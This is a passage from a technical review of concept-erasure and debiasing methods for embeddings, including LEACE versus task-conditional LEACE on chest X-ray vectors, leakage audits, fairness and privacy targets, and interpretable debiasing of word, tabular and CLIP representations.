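$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

4. If the vectors are guarded overall, the left side is zero. If they are also guarded within each diagnosis, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are zero, so the last term must be zero too.
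5. Both diagnoses occur, and the correlation means that *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₀ differ. The only remaining possibility is that *μ*₁ equals *μ*₀, in which case no linear predictor can recover the diagnosis.

For example, suppose each vector has just two numbers. One is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 for a tube and 0 otherwise. LEACE replaces the tube number with a constant. Since the diagnosis number is also correlated with tubes, LEACE subtracts 0.77 from it for every image with a tube. Apart from a constant added to every image, the diagnosis number becomes:

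| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.23 |

Images with and without tubes now have the same average, 0.11, as guardedness requires. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can still tell from the number whether an image shows a tube. The edit has also moved images of treated collapsed lungs close to those that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube (0.23 compared with 0). With noisier vectors, a linear predictor would often confuse the two.

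SPLINCE faces the same conflict as LEACE. It keeps the linear task signal by design, so it must leave some covariance with the attribute within at least one task label. He et al. also prove a nonlinear version. If the vectors are fully independent of an attribute that is correlated with the task, but still carry any information about the task, then someone who knows the task label can infer something about the attribute from them. Nonlinear erasers that aim for full independence, such as Obliviator, therefore face the same conflict.

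When the task label and the protected attribute are uncorrelated, vectors can be guarded both overall and within each label, but the first does not guarantee the second. LEACE removes one direction, while the attribute may lie along a different direction in each label's vectors.

### Erasing within each task label

Task-conditional LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, removes the covariance with the attribute within each task label and leaves the covariance that comes from the label. It whitens the vectors, projects out the directions of *c*₀ and *c*₁, and reverses the whitening. When the task and attribute each have two values, it removes at most two directions. In the two-number example, it leaves the diagnosis unchanged and replaces the tube number with the tube rate for that diagnosis, 0.39 or 0.01, so the result contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis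 provides.

Fitting the edit requires data with both labels, but the same map applies to every new image, so the hospital does not need to know a new patient's diagnosis or whether they had a tube. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) describes an older linear method with a similar aim. It erases the attribute only among cases whose correct answer is "yes", so that later classifiers recognize those cases equally often in each group.

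The table gives AUROCs for the X-rays, based on vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. He and colleagues tested each edit on patients whose images they had not used to fit it. For the tube-detection rows, they trained linear and neural probes and used whichever did better on validation data, except where the row specifies a linear probe.

| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
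|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE greatly weakened the linear probe for collapsed lungs but hardly affected the neural probe. Most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the vectors, in a form that a linear predictor could not use. Task-conditional LEACE avoided 76% of the linear probe's drop in performance, with about the same conditional leakage. For someone who trains a neural network on the vectors, the choice between the two methods makes little difference (0.903 compared with 0.897).

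The linear probe's performance dropped mainly for treated patients, as the two-number example would suggest. In comparisons with images that showed neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, its AUROC after LEACE fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for treated collapsed lungs and from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated ones. After task-conditional LEACE, it was 0.887 for treated and 0.854 for untreated collapsed lungs.

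The cost of LEACE can be estimated before anyone edits the vectors. Let *a* be the linear probe's AUROC for the task among cases with the same attribute value. If its scores follow normal curves with equal spread, and it separates the task labels equally well with and without the attribute, then its AUROC for the comparisons that suffer most is

$$\Phi\bigl((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* = 0.886 and β = 0.77, this gives 0.61, which matches the measured 0.614. The close match is partly luck. LEACE also lowered *a*, which the formula ignores, and it equalized the averages only approximately on new patients, which works in the other direction.

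Neither edit prevents a neural network from detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Against linear probes, task-conditional LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE on new patients, because it had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. To separate this estimation error from the effect of the target, He and colleagues fitted both edits to the embeddings that the hospital would release. Linear probes then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE.

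Two other image networks gave similar results, although conditional leakage was about 0.02 higher with task-conditional LEACE than with LEACE. All of this evidence comes from one task and one attribute at one hospital, and the researchers had explored the same data before they fixed their hypotheses.

### Two checks that pass when information remains

A hospital might check its edited vectors by training a linear probe to detect tubes and confirming that it does no better than chance. After LEACE, a probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees that result. The check therefore doesn't show whether a probe could detect tubes in new patients, or whether a neural network or someone who knows the diagnosis could detect them.

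Another common check compares an attack on the vectors with a guess from the task label alone, but it can miss information that the vectors add. The attack on the LEACE vectors scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, even though the conditional AUROC of 0.771 shows that the vectors contain information about the protected attribute beyond what the diagnosis provides.

The comparison with the label-only guess fails because about 80% of the image pairs used to compute the ordinary AUROC have different diagnoses. LEACE disrupts the ranking of those pairs, which lowers the overall score. Conditional leakage shows up only in the remaining 20%, so it has little effect on the score. An attack that beats the label-only guess proves conditional leakage, but there may still be leakage when the attack falls short. The ordinary AUROC would also make task-conditional LEACE look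 leakier than LEACE (0.857 compared with 0.804), although the two reveal nearly the same information beyond the diagnosis.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, relied on such a comparison for a system that transmits features of face photographs to detect smiling while hiding gender. Guessing gender from the true smiling label is right 58.0% of the time, and their attack on the vectors was right 54.8% of the time. They concluded that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the smiling prediction does. But an attack that used only the system's smiling predictions was right 57.4% of the time. The system computes those predictions from the same vectors, so a good attack on the vectors should do at least as well, and the 54.8% must understate how much the vectors reveal. The edit may still work, since it fits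 a separate LEACE projection for each task label, but this comparison cannot establish that.

### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

To see how the results depend on the correlation, He and colleagues used the CelebA photographs, which are labelled for attributes such as smiling, wearing lipstick and having a big nose. They formed 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the information to hide, and tested vectors from four general-purpose image networks. The strength of the correlation, |β|, ranged from 0 to 0.68.

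LEACE left 92% to 97% of the conditional leakage in place, measured by how far the average conditional AUROC exceeded 0.5. That AUROC was still between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network. Linear probes without access to the task label scored only 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, so the remaining information was mostly nonlinear.

Task-conditional LEACE helped only where the correlation was strong. He and colleagues looked at the part of the linear task loss that comes from comparing a face with the hidden attribute to one without it. In the third of task-attribute pairs with the strongest correlations, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss, or 0.020 to 0.022 in AUROC. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. This makes sense because task-conditional LEACE can remove two directions where LEACE removes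 one, and it has little to protect in return when the correlation is weak.

Before the main experiment, the researchers predicted that this loss would fall on average over all 85 pairs. It fell for all four networks, but the result was not statistically significant after they corrected for twelve tests (p-values of 0.056 to 0.109). They also predicted that conditional leakage would not rise noticeably, and it was in fact slightly lower than with LEACE. The evidence for the new edit therefore comes from strongly correlated pairs, including the X-rays.

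### A correction that adds information

An edit can even increase conditional leakage. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) proposed a correction for chest X-ray vectors. The correction uses linear regression to predict each number in the vector from the patient's recorded age, sex and race, then subtracts the prediction. In one set of embeddings, this lowered a linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507, with little change in accuracy at detecting diseases.

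He and colleagues applied the correction to chest tubes and tested it with a neural probe. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the probe recovered more information about tubes from the corrected vectors than from the original ones. The conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO. For the two other networks, it rose from 0.814 to 0.880 and from 0.803 to 0.946.

The increase is possible because the correction uses each patient's actual tube label. Suppose a vector consists only of the number 1 for a collapsed lung or 0 for none. It reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does. In the regression, the number is 0.77 higher on average for patients with a tube, so the correction subtracts 0.77 from each of them. This produces the four values in the table for the two-number example, which reveal the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis. LEACE would turn this vector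 into a constant, which loses the diagnosis but adds no information about the tube. Weber and colleagues did not test conditional leakage. The effect could be smaller in the use they intended, because sex or race may be much less correlated with a diagnosis than a chest tube is.

### Which target suits fairness

Erasing an attribute overall and erasing it within each task label correspond to different definitions of fairness. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if vectors have the same distribution in every group, any later classifier that uses the same threshold for everyone satisfies demographic parity. If the vectors have the same distribution only among people with the same task label, the classifier satisfies equalized odds, meaning that false alarms and missed cases are equally common in every group. A perfect classifier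 satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups.

Parikh and colleagues used a neural method to compare full invariance with invariance within each label. On the Adult data, full invariance reduced the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.28 to 0.40 and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Invariance within each label reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.86. On data about crime in different communities, however, it increased the equalized-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

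A change in base rates also affects the targets differently. If a disease becomes more common among women but presents the same way as before, vectors that matched between men and women within each diagnosis will still match, but vectors that matched overall may not, because the mix of sick and healthy women has changed.

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues argue against both targets for medical diagnosis. Full invariance would require a breast cancer detector to flag men and women equally often. If the sick patients in one group tend to be more seriously ill, invariance within each diagnosis can give patients with different severity the same representation. Invariance within each diagnosis also conflicts with calibration, which requires a predicted risk of 30% to mean the same thing in every group.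 They accept that demographic parity may be reasonable for allocating scarce resources, and point out that a developer can equalize error rates directly, without forcing the vectors to match.

Erasing within task labels is fair only if the labels are fair. In their admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues added points to men's scores and subtracted them from women's. An edit that protects whatever those scores reveal about gender would treat the added bias as part of the task. People who distrust the labels have a reason to erase the attribute overall and accept the loss of accuracy.

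### Which target suits privacy

For privacy, the choice depends on what the recipient is allowed to know. If a hospital shares vectors for diagnosing collapsed lungs, recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis, and they can already infer something about chest tubes from it. Blocking that inference makes the vectors less useful and protects little, so it is better to erase tube information within each diagnosis. If the hospital publishes vectors with no particular task in mind, it hasn't agreed to reveal what any label implies about tubes, so erasing tube information overall is easier to justify.

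Stadler and colleagues define this aim in terms of least privilege, a principle from computer security under which a program gets only the access it needs. A representation meets their standard if, for every attribute *S*,

$$\frac{P(\text{guess } S \text{ correctly from the vectors and the task label})}{P(\text{guess } S \text{ correctly from the task label alone})} \le 2^{\gamma}$$

with γ close to zero. They prove that a useful representation cannot achieve this for every attribute at once, provided that the correct label is never completely certain from the input. If the vectors raise the accuracy of predicting the task from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5, there is some attribute for which the ratio is also at least 1.5. That attribute may be an artificial one that nobody cares about. The theorem therefore does not stop a hospital from protecting chest tubes, but it does rule out a guarantee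 that useful vectors reveal nothing else.

Even a representation that met the standard could cause harm, because the task label itself may reveal the protected attribute. In the X-ray data, the chance that a patient had a chest tube is about 7% across all images, but it rises to 39% if the patient is known to have a collapsed lung. Editing the vectors cannot prevent this inference as long as recipients can still learn the diagnosis.

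## Whether the dimensions of a debiased representation can still be read

Debiasing a word or text embedding rarely makes its dimensions harder to read, because they already had little readable meaning. Rotating all the vectors together changes the numbers in them but keeps every length and cosine the same. Nothing in ordinary training favors one rotation over another, so no single number has to have a specific meaning.

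By contrast, each number in a record about a person has a name, such as age or income for a loan applicant. A neural network that turns the record into a debiased code loses these names, so some researchers have looked for edits that keep them. Others have tried to create readable dimensions in embeddings that had none, or to make the edit itself visible. Few have tested whether people can read the result.

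### Subtracting what the protected attribute predicts

The simplest way to keep the names is to edit each feature separately. He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, treat each column of a table as a vector with one entry per person. They subtract from the column the part that the protected attribute predicts linearly. If *x* is a feature and *p* is a single protected attribute, both with their averages set to zero, the edited feature is

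$$r = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p$$

Suppose men earn $50,000 on average and women $40,000, in a dataset with equal numbers of each. The edit subtracts $5,000 from every man's income and adds $5,000 to every woman's. A man who earns $55,000 and a woman who earns $45,000 both get an edited income of $50,000, because each earns $5,000 more than the average for their gender.

An adjustable setting, λ, puts back a share of what the edit removed:

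$$r'(\lambda) = r + \lambda\,(x - r)$$

At λ = 0 the feature is uncorrelated with the attribute, and at λ = 1 it is the original feature. At λ = 0.5, the man's income would be $52,500 and the woman's $47,500.

The edited column is still named "income" and is still in dollars, but it now measures income relative to other people of the same gender. This new meaning is clear, but someone who read the value as a salary would be wrong about nearly everyone.

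He and colleagues offer two arguments that the edited features are almost as interpretable as the originals, but tested neither with people. One is a before-and-after comparison on data about credit, reoffending and income. The correlation between a feature and its edited version averaged 0.993 or 0.994 in all three datasets. But a high average can hide large changes in the features that matter most, those strongly correlated with the protected attribute. If a feature has a correlation of ρ with the protected attribute, its edited version has a correlation of √(1 − ρ²) with the original. This correlation is 0.995 when ρ = 0.1, but only 0.8 when ρ = 0.6. The income data have 103 features to edit, so a few large changes would barely affect the average.

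The other argument is a proof that, in linear regression with λ = 0, each edited feature gets the same coefficient that the original would get in a regression that also includes the protected attribute. An analyst can therefore still read the coefficient on edited income as the effect of income among people of the same gender. The proof does not cover other values of λ or other kinds of model, although the researchers found similar coefficients in logistic regression.

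In a synthetic example, the edit reduced accuracy modestly, from 87.0% to 81.1%. Before the edit, one protected group made up 76.2% of the people a classifier put in one class and 36.5% of those it put in the other. After the edit, these shares were 62.7% and 52.9%.

Nonlinear predictors can still detect the protected attribute, sometimes easily. Suppose one group averages 2.4 earlier offences and another averages 1.6. The original counts are whole numbers, so subtracting each group's average leaves every value in the first group 0.6 above a whole number and every value in the second 0.4 above one, which is enough to identify each person's group. In the income data, a predictor guessed the protected attribute with 72% accuracy from the outputs of a random forest trained on the edited features, compared with 67% for always guessing the larger group. When logistic regression replaced the forest,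 the predictor did no better than 67%.

The method also needs to know each new person's protected attribute, because it subtracts a different amount for each group. Weber and colleagues later applied the same operation to chest X-ray vectors, where it could add information about the attribute for anyone who knew the diagnosis.

### Correction vectors

A neural network can make more flexible edits and still keep the original feature names if it outputs one number for each feature. *Fair Interpretable Learning via Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to produce a correction *w* for each person's record *x*, and uses *x* + *w* as the debiased record. It also trains a second network to predict the protected attribute from the debiased record, and trains the first to make those predictions fail. Reversing the initial scaling of the features puts each correction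 in the original units, so an auditor can see, for example, that it removed 0.2 earlier offences or added three points to a test score.

In a model that ranked defendants by risk, a fairness correction lowered the average number of earlier offences from 2.41 to 2.21 for Black defendants and from 1.58 to 1.49 for white defendants. This narrowed the gap by about 12%, which is roughly what one would expect from such a correction.

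A longer paper by largely the same group shows how unusual that result is. In *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to four existing neural methods and added one based on invertible networks. The invertible version learns to map everyone's record to one that could have come from a single reference group, and the correction is the new record minus the old. For each dataset, the researchers chose one feature on which they expected the gap between groups to shrink. The table gives each group's average on that feature for some of their models.

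| Feature | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier offences | Adversarial ranker | 1.85 and 2.56 | 1.80 and 2.50 |
| Earlier offences | Invertible network | 1.85 and 2.56 | 0.92 and 0.90 |
| Earlier offences | Variational autoencoder | 1.85 and 2.56 | 2.18 and 3.61 |
| Law school test score | Adversarial ranker | 37.7 and 28.9 | 33.1 and 30.9 |
| Law school test score | Invertible network | 37.7 and 28.9 | 39.9 and 50.6 |
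| Capital gain ($) | Invertible network | 610 and 1,293 | 6,370 and 37,664 |
| Capital gain ($) | Variational autoencoder | 610 and 1,293 | −11,423 and −10,696 |

The variational autoencoder doubled the gap in earlier offences, yet its decisions were fair overall by the paper's measures. It also gave people an average capital gain of about minus $11,000, although the original values are never negative. The invertible network had the best balance of accuracy and fairness of any classifier, but it multiplied the gap in capital gains by 46.

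These results are possible because later layers process the corrected record before the model makes a decision. If those layers subtract capital gain or combine it with another feature, a wider gap in the record can produce a narrower gap in the decisions. Training rewards only the final result, so the value labelled "capital gain" need not still represent capital gain. Cerrato and colleagues observe that corrections were more intuitive in the two models with only one layer after the corrected record. They write that these models clearly closed the gap in every dataset, but in their own figures the gap in earlier offences barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71 in one model and 0.69 in the other. They suggest limiting the size of corrections in future.

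A corrected income is therefore still income only in a limited sense. With linear orthogonalization, it has a definite meaning that an analyst can state in a sentence. Correction vectors guarantee its label and unit but not its meaning, so someone has to check whether the corrections are small and sensible. The researchers did this themselves by inspecting averages. They propose using the check to choose between models, since a developer could reject one whose corrections look excessive.

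Keeping the names did not significantly change fairness in repeated comparisons of each readable model with its ordinary version, except on the law school data, where the readable ranker was better on one fairness measure and worse on another. However, neither version hid the protected attribute well. Measured by AUROC, the attribute was almost as easy to recover from the new representations as from the original data, although measures based on accuracy had made the methods look better at hiding it.

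Visible corrections also raise an objection that hidden ones avoid. Changing the number of offences in a person's data looks like rewriting their history, and Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that it might be unlawful. They reply that every debiased representation alters people's data, and that a visible change at least lets someone refuse the decision. The longer paper adds that explicit penalties for members of an advantaged group might conflict with their rights against discrimination. It also suggests that the corrections could help meet the European Union's requirement for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but leaves the question to lawyers.

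### Rotating gender into one dimension

For embeddings without named dimensions, a rotation can create one. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, start with a list of words that have one of two labels, such as male and female. Their method, DensRay, looks for the direction *q* along which words with different labels are far apart and words with the same label are close together. With *d* for the difference between the vectors of two words, it maximizes

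$$\alpha_{1}\sum_{\text{different labels}} (q \cdot d)^2 \;-\; \alpha_{2}\sum_{\text{same label}} (q \cdot d)^2$$

where the α's set the weight of each part and *q* has length 1. The solution is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the differences, so it requires no trial and error. Rotating the embedding so that *q* becomes the first axis puts the label's information in the first number of every vector. No cosine changes, so the rotation loses nothing.

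To test whether such a dimension is readable, Dufter and Schütze used it to predict scores for new words and compared the predictions with existing dictionaries of word scores. They tested positive and negative sentiment in five languages and concreteness in English. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, slightly below the 0.62 for the direction from a linear support vector machine. The test was automatic and did not include gender.

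For gender, the researchers gave examples and left a quantitative evaluation to future work. Before they deleted the gender dimension, "housewife" was among the occupations that leaned most strongly female, with a cosine of 0.55 with "woman" and 0.34 with "man". Afterwards, "lawyer" leaned most strongly female (0.27 and 0.16). The male end of the list changed less. "Maestro", "skipper", "marksman" and "hitman" were among the five most male-leaning occupations both before and after, though their gaps were smaller afterwards.

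Deleting the first number after this rotation has the same effect on cosines as projecting out *q*. Debiasing therefore removes the only dimension the method made readable, and the others are as hard to interpret as before. The method does let a person inspect the gender dimension before deleting it, for example by listing the words with the highest and lowest values on it.

### Assigning a meaning to every dimension

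*Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) presents BiImp, a method that gives the other dimensions a meaning too, by changing how word2vec learns its vectors from text. BiImp takes 600 groups of related words from WordNet, a lexical database, and assigns two groups to each of 300 dimensions. During training, a penalty pushes one group's words towards high values on that dimension and the other's towards low values. The push weakens once a word's value is well on the correct side. Words outside these groups move too, because training still places them near words that occur in similar contexts.

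An automatic score measures readability by comparing the words with the most extreme values at each end of each dimension with 110 categories of related words from a separate collection. If the 25 most extreme words at one end include three of five words needed to represent a category, that end scores at least 60 out of 100. The reported score is the average of each dimension's best match.

| | Positive end | Negative end | Syntactic analogies |
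|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word2vec | 12.8 | 12.9 | 67.6% |
| BiImp with a gender dimension, weak push | 36.9 | 38.5 | 66.6% |
| BiImp with a gender dimension, strong push | 54.3 | 58.5 | 45.6% |

This is the clearest evidence in the literature covered here that a method can make an embedding more readable. With a weak push, the readability score roughly triples and the analogy score falls by one percentage point. With the strongest push, the analogy score falls by nearly a third. Şenel and colleagues did not ask people to interpret the dimensions, but they cite earlier work in which the readability score agreed well with human judgement. The test also resembles the training fairly closely, since both use lists of words that belong together.

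The versions in the table assign one dimension to gender, with male words at one end and female words at the other. In a version with only this dimension assigned, the positions of occupations along it agreed better with people's ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is than positions along the he–she line did. In this case, at least, human ratings provide direct evidence that the dimension measures gender.

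Deleting the gender dimension reduced direct bias but did not eliminate it, so the researchers then applied the debiasing methods of Bolukbasi et al. and Prost et al. On occupation prediction from biographies, the average gap between men and women was 0.087 after strong debiasing of ordinary word2vec, and 0.066 after BiImp and strong debiasing. Accuracy was just under 70% in both cases, compared with 71.7% before any edit.

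Şenel and colleagues report no readability score for the vectors after debiasing. Deleting one number leaves the other 299 unchanged, so that step should not make them harder to read. The projection that follows might, because it changes every remaining number. If the leftover gender direction is spread evenly over the 299 dimensions, and a word's cosine with it is 0.1, each number changes by about a tenth of its typical size. Most dimensions would then keep most of their extreme words. Dimensions for concepts closely related to gender, such as family or clothing, could change much more, and a reader would most want to check those.

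### Pictures of the edit

A person can also try to understand the edit without reading the dimensions. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) presents a web-based tool that draws each step of a debiasing method in two dimensions, covering simple projection, hard debiasing, INLP and OSCaR. The user chooses some words, and the tool rotates the view so that the gender direction runs from left to right. The vertical axis shows the direction of greatest remaining variation among the chosen words. During a projection, all the words slide onto a vertical line. The tool then picks a new view of the edited vectors, since the old one would show only that line. It can also list a word's nearest neighbours in the full space before and after the edit.

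Readers can see problems in these pictures that they would miss in a single score. After hard debiasing, "receptionist" is still beside "homemaker", and "lawyer" beside "engineer". The words no longer have a position on the gender direction, but the old stereotypes can still be recovered from their neighbors. Another example uses vectors for 70 million merchants, derived from card payments. The restaurants were separated mainly by location, with Los Angeles on one side of the picture and the San Francisco Bay Area on the other. After the researchers projected location out, the restaurants grouped by type of food instead.

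The tool may also help people choose a better direction to remove. The researchers used it to select male and female first names, then searched automatically for the combination that most reduced a WEAT score. On a different set of words, projecting out the resulting direction lowered WEAT from 1.59 to 0.90, while projecting out the difference between the average male and female names lowered it to 1.10. The advantage was small in a sentence inference test, where 38.6% of answers were correctly neutral with the searched direction and 37.9% with the difference of averages.

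VERB is the only one of these approaches with reported user feedback. Its seven users were three people who had attended a tutorial, two graduate students and two researchers at an industrial laboratory. They found it clear and useful, though some did not know the debiasing methods and asked for explanations or side-by-side comparisons. This is evidence that people like the tool, but testing whether it helps them understand an edit would require giving them a task, such as finding leftover bias, and comparing their results with those of people who lacked the tool.

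A plot that shows no bias is also weak evidence that the embedding has none. The user sees a few chosen words in two dimensions, while the vectors have 50 or 300. Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten gender directions and found that a linear classifier could still recover gender. A plot of a few occupations might not reveal this.

### Sparse autoencoders that isolate gender

With their few active features, sparse autoencoders seem to offer readable parts without retraining the original model. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, apply this to CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space so that a text can be used to search for images. Their method, DeBiasLens, works as follows:

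1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for photographs of faces, or for captions, without demographic labels.
2. Use labeled examples to find features that are active for nearly everyone in one group but not in the others. Select the feature with the highest average activity for each group.
3. Set the selected features to zero and reconstruct the vector.
4. Blend the reconstruction with the original vector, usually in the proportion 60 to 40.

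An and colleagues present the photographs that activate each feature most strongly as evidence that the features are readable. The photographs for each feature appear to share a gender, age group or race. They can suggest a label, but they show only the feature's strongest activations, and the labels were sometimes incomplete. When the researchers trained on other data, one "female" feature also responded to hairstyle, and a "male" feature in text also responded to the word "practice". Of 25 features selected for age, 40% leaned towards one gender.

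A better test is whether switching off a feature affects the attribute it is named after. The table gives the skew in image search results, which measures how far the groups are from equal shares (0 means equal). All four versions use only the reconstructed vector, without blending.

| Bias measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
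| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

The age and race features pass this test, but the gender features fail it. Switching off the gender features reduced gender skew hardly more than switching off random features, and less than switching off the age features. Gender skew was 18.8 without any edit in a nearly identical test, so most of the improvement must have come from replacing the vectors with reconstructions, which lose many kinds of information, rather than from a readable "gender feature". Gender features in CLIP's text vectors were more specific, and switching them off reduced gender skew with almost no effect on age.

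Reconstruction also makes CLIP less accurate. On a test with ten easily recognized kinds of object, its accuracy was 99.5% with the original image vectors, 97.5% with the usual blend and 59.1% with reconstructions alone.

### Sparse features as a guide to a projection

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălău, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) suggest that switching features off can do so much damage because features rarely represent "male" or "female" alone. They think the features are closer to "human and male" or "human and female", so switching both off removes much of the vector's information about people, including their hair.

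Their alternative, Select-and-Project, uses the features to find a better direction for an ordinary projection. They choose 16 features out of 16,384, train a classifier to predict gender from them, and add up the features' directions using the classifier's weights. Male features get positive weights and female features negative ones, so the shared part cancels:

$$(\text{human} + \text{male}) - (\text{human} + \text{female}) = \text{male} - \text{female}$$

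They tested the edits on celebrity photographs. Imbalance is the divergence between the gender mix of the search results and that of the whole collection. The last column gives the lowest AUROC for hair color of any group.

| | Imbalance | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Features switched off | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| All feature directions projected out | 0.035 | 0.629 |
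| One combined direction projected out | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Ordinary gender probe's direction projected out | 0.146 | 0.754 |

The combined direction preserved hair color almost perfectly but removed less of the imbalance than the harsher edits. It still did better than the direction from an ordinary gender probe, which increased the imbalance. The researchers think that restricting the direction to a few relevant features keeps it from picking up accidental correlations.

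Bărbălău and colleagues did not test whether people can interpret the 16 features, but one of their results suggests that names are a poor guide to them. When they selected the features that best matched the phrases "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and projected those out, imbalance rose from 0.114 to 0.165. Selecting the features whose activity differed most between pictures of men and women worked much better. A reader can inspect the features that went into the removed direction, but the debiased vectors are ordinary CLIP vectors without that direction, and their dimensions are no more readable than before.

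### Why a list of bias dimensions can mislead

A simpler approach, without the autoencoder, is to find the numbers in a CLIP vector that best predict gender and replace them with neutral values. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports that replacing 100 of CLIP's 512 dimensions lowered the accuracy of an attribute probe by less than 1%. A list of 100 "gender dimensions" and 412 others would therefore be easy to understand but wrong.

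A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every dimension differs slightly between men and women, by the same amount relative to its random variation, and the dimensions vary independently. The distance between the groups, measured in units of that variation, then grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Removing 100 of 512 dimensions reduces this distance by only 10%. The accuracy of a linear probe would fall from 99% to 98.2%, and would still be 95% if half the dimensions were removed.

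In the same example, all 512 small differences together form a single direction, the line between the two groups' averages. Projecting out that direction would reduce a linear probe to chance. The paper therefore recommends removing a subspace, a set of directions that each involve many coordinates. This is also why DensRay can collect much of an attribute in one number by rotating the vectors, which selecting from the original numbers would not achieve. An edit that works well is therefore hard to describe in terms of dimensions, because it changes all of them a little.

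Lists of sparse features could mislead in the same way. The features are directions rather than single coordinates, so they have a better chance of isolating gender, but unselected features may contain the rest of the gender signal. Both sparse-autoencoder papers evaluate removal mainly by the balance of search results, which can improve even if a new probe still recovers gender from the edited vectors.

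## What an audit of a debiased representation can establish

An auditor who receives debiased vectors can start by training a probe to recover gender from them. If the probe fails, the auditor learns only about that probe, since a different one, or the same one with more training data, might do better. Suppose the probe guesses gender correctly for 51% of 2,000 new people, half of them women. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that this probe would be right about no more than 53% of similar people.

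### Stereotypes that survive among neighbours

The best-known audit of this kind is by Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They tested two debiased word embeddings. One was the hard-debiased Google News embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other was GN-GloVe, a 2018 version of GloVe whose training pushes gender into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They labeled the rest as male-leaning or female-leaning by their position on the he–she line in the original vectors, and looked for traces of those labels in the debiased ones:

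- They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and had a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups without seeing the labels.
- They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly leaning words and had it guess the labels of the other 4,000.
- They counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that number with the word's own original lean.

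| | Google News, original | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Most of the stereotype survives because removing one direction hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. For two vectors of length 1,

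$$w \cdot v = (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g) + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

where *g* is the gender direction and *w*⊥ and *v*⊥ are what remains after projection. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.5 and each has a gender component of 0.2. Gender then contributes only 0.04 to their similarity, and after projection and rescaling their cosine is still 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still next to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Pairs such as "receptionist" and "softball", which owe most of their similarity to gender, are exceptions.

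Gonen and Goldberg also ran WEAT on debiased embeddings, using first names like Amy and John because hard debiasing handles words such as "girl" and "her" specially. Women's names were still closer to family words and men's names to career words. The association of women's names with arts and men's names with mathematics also remained statistically significant.

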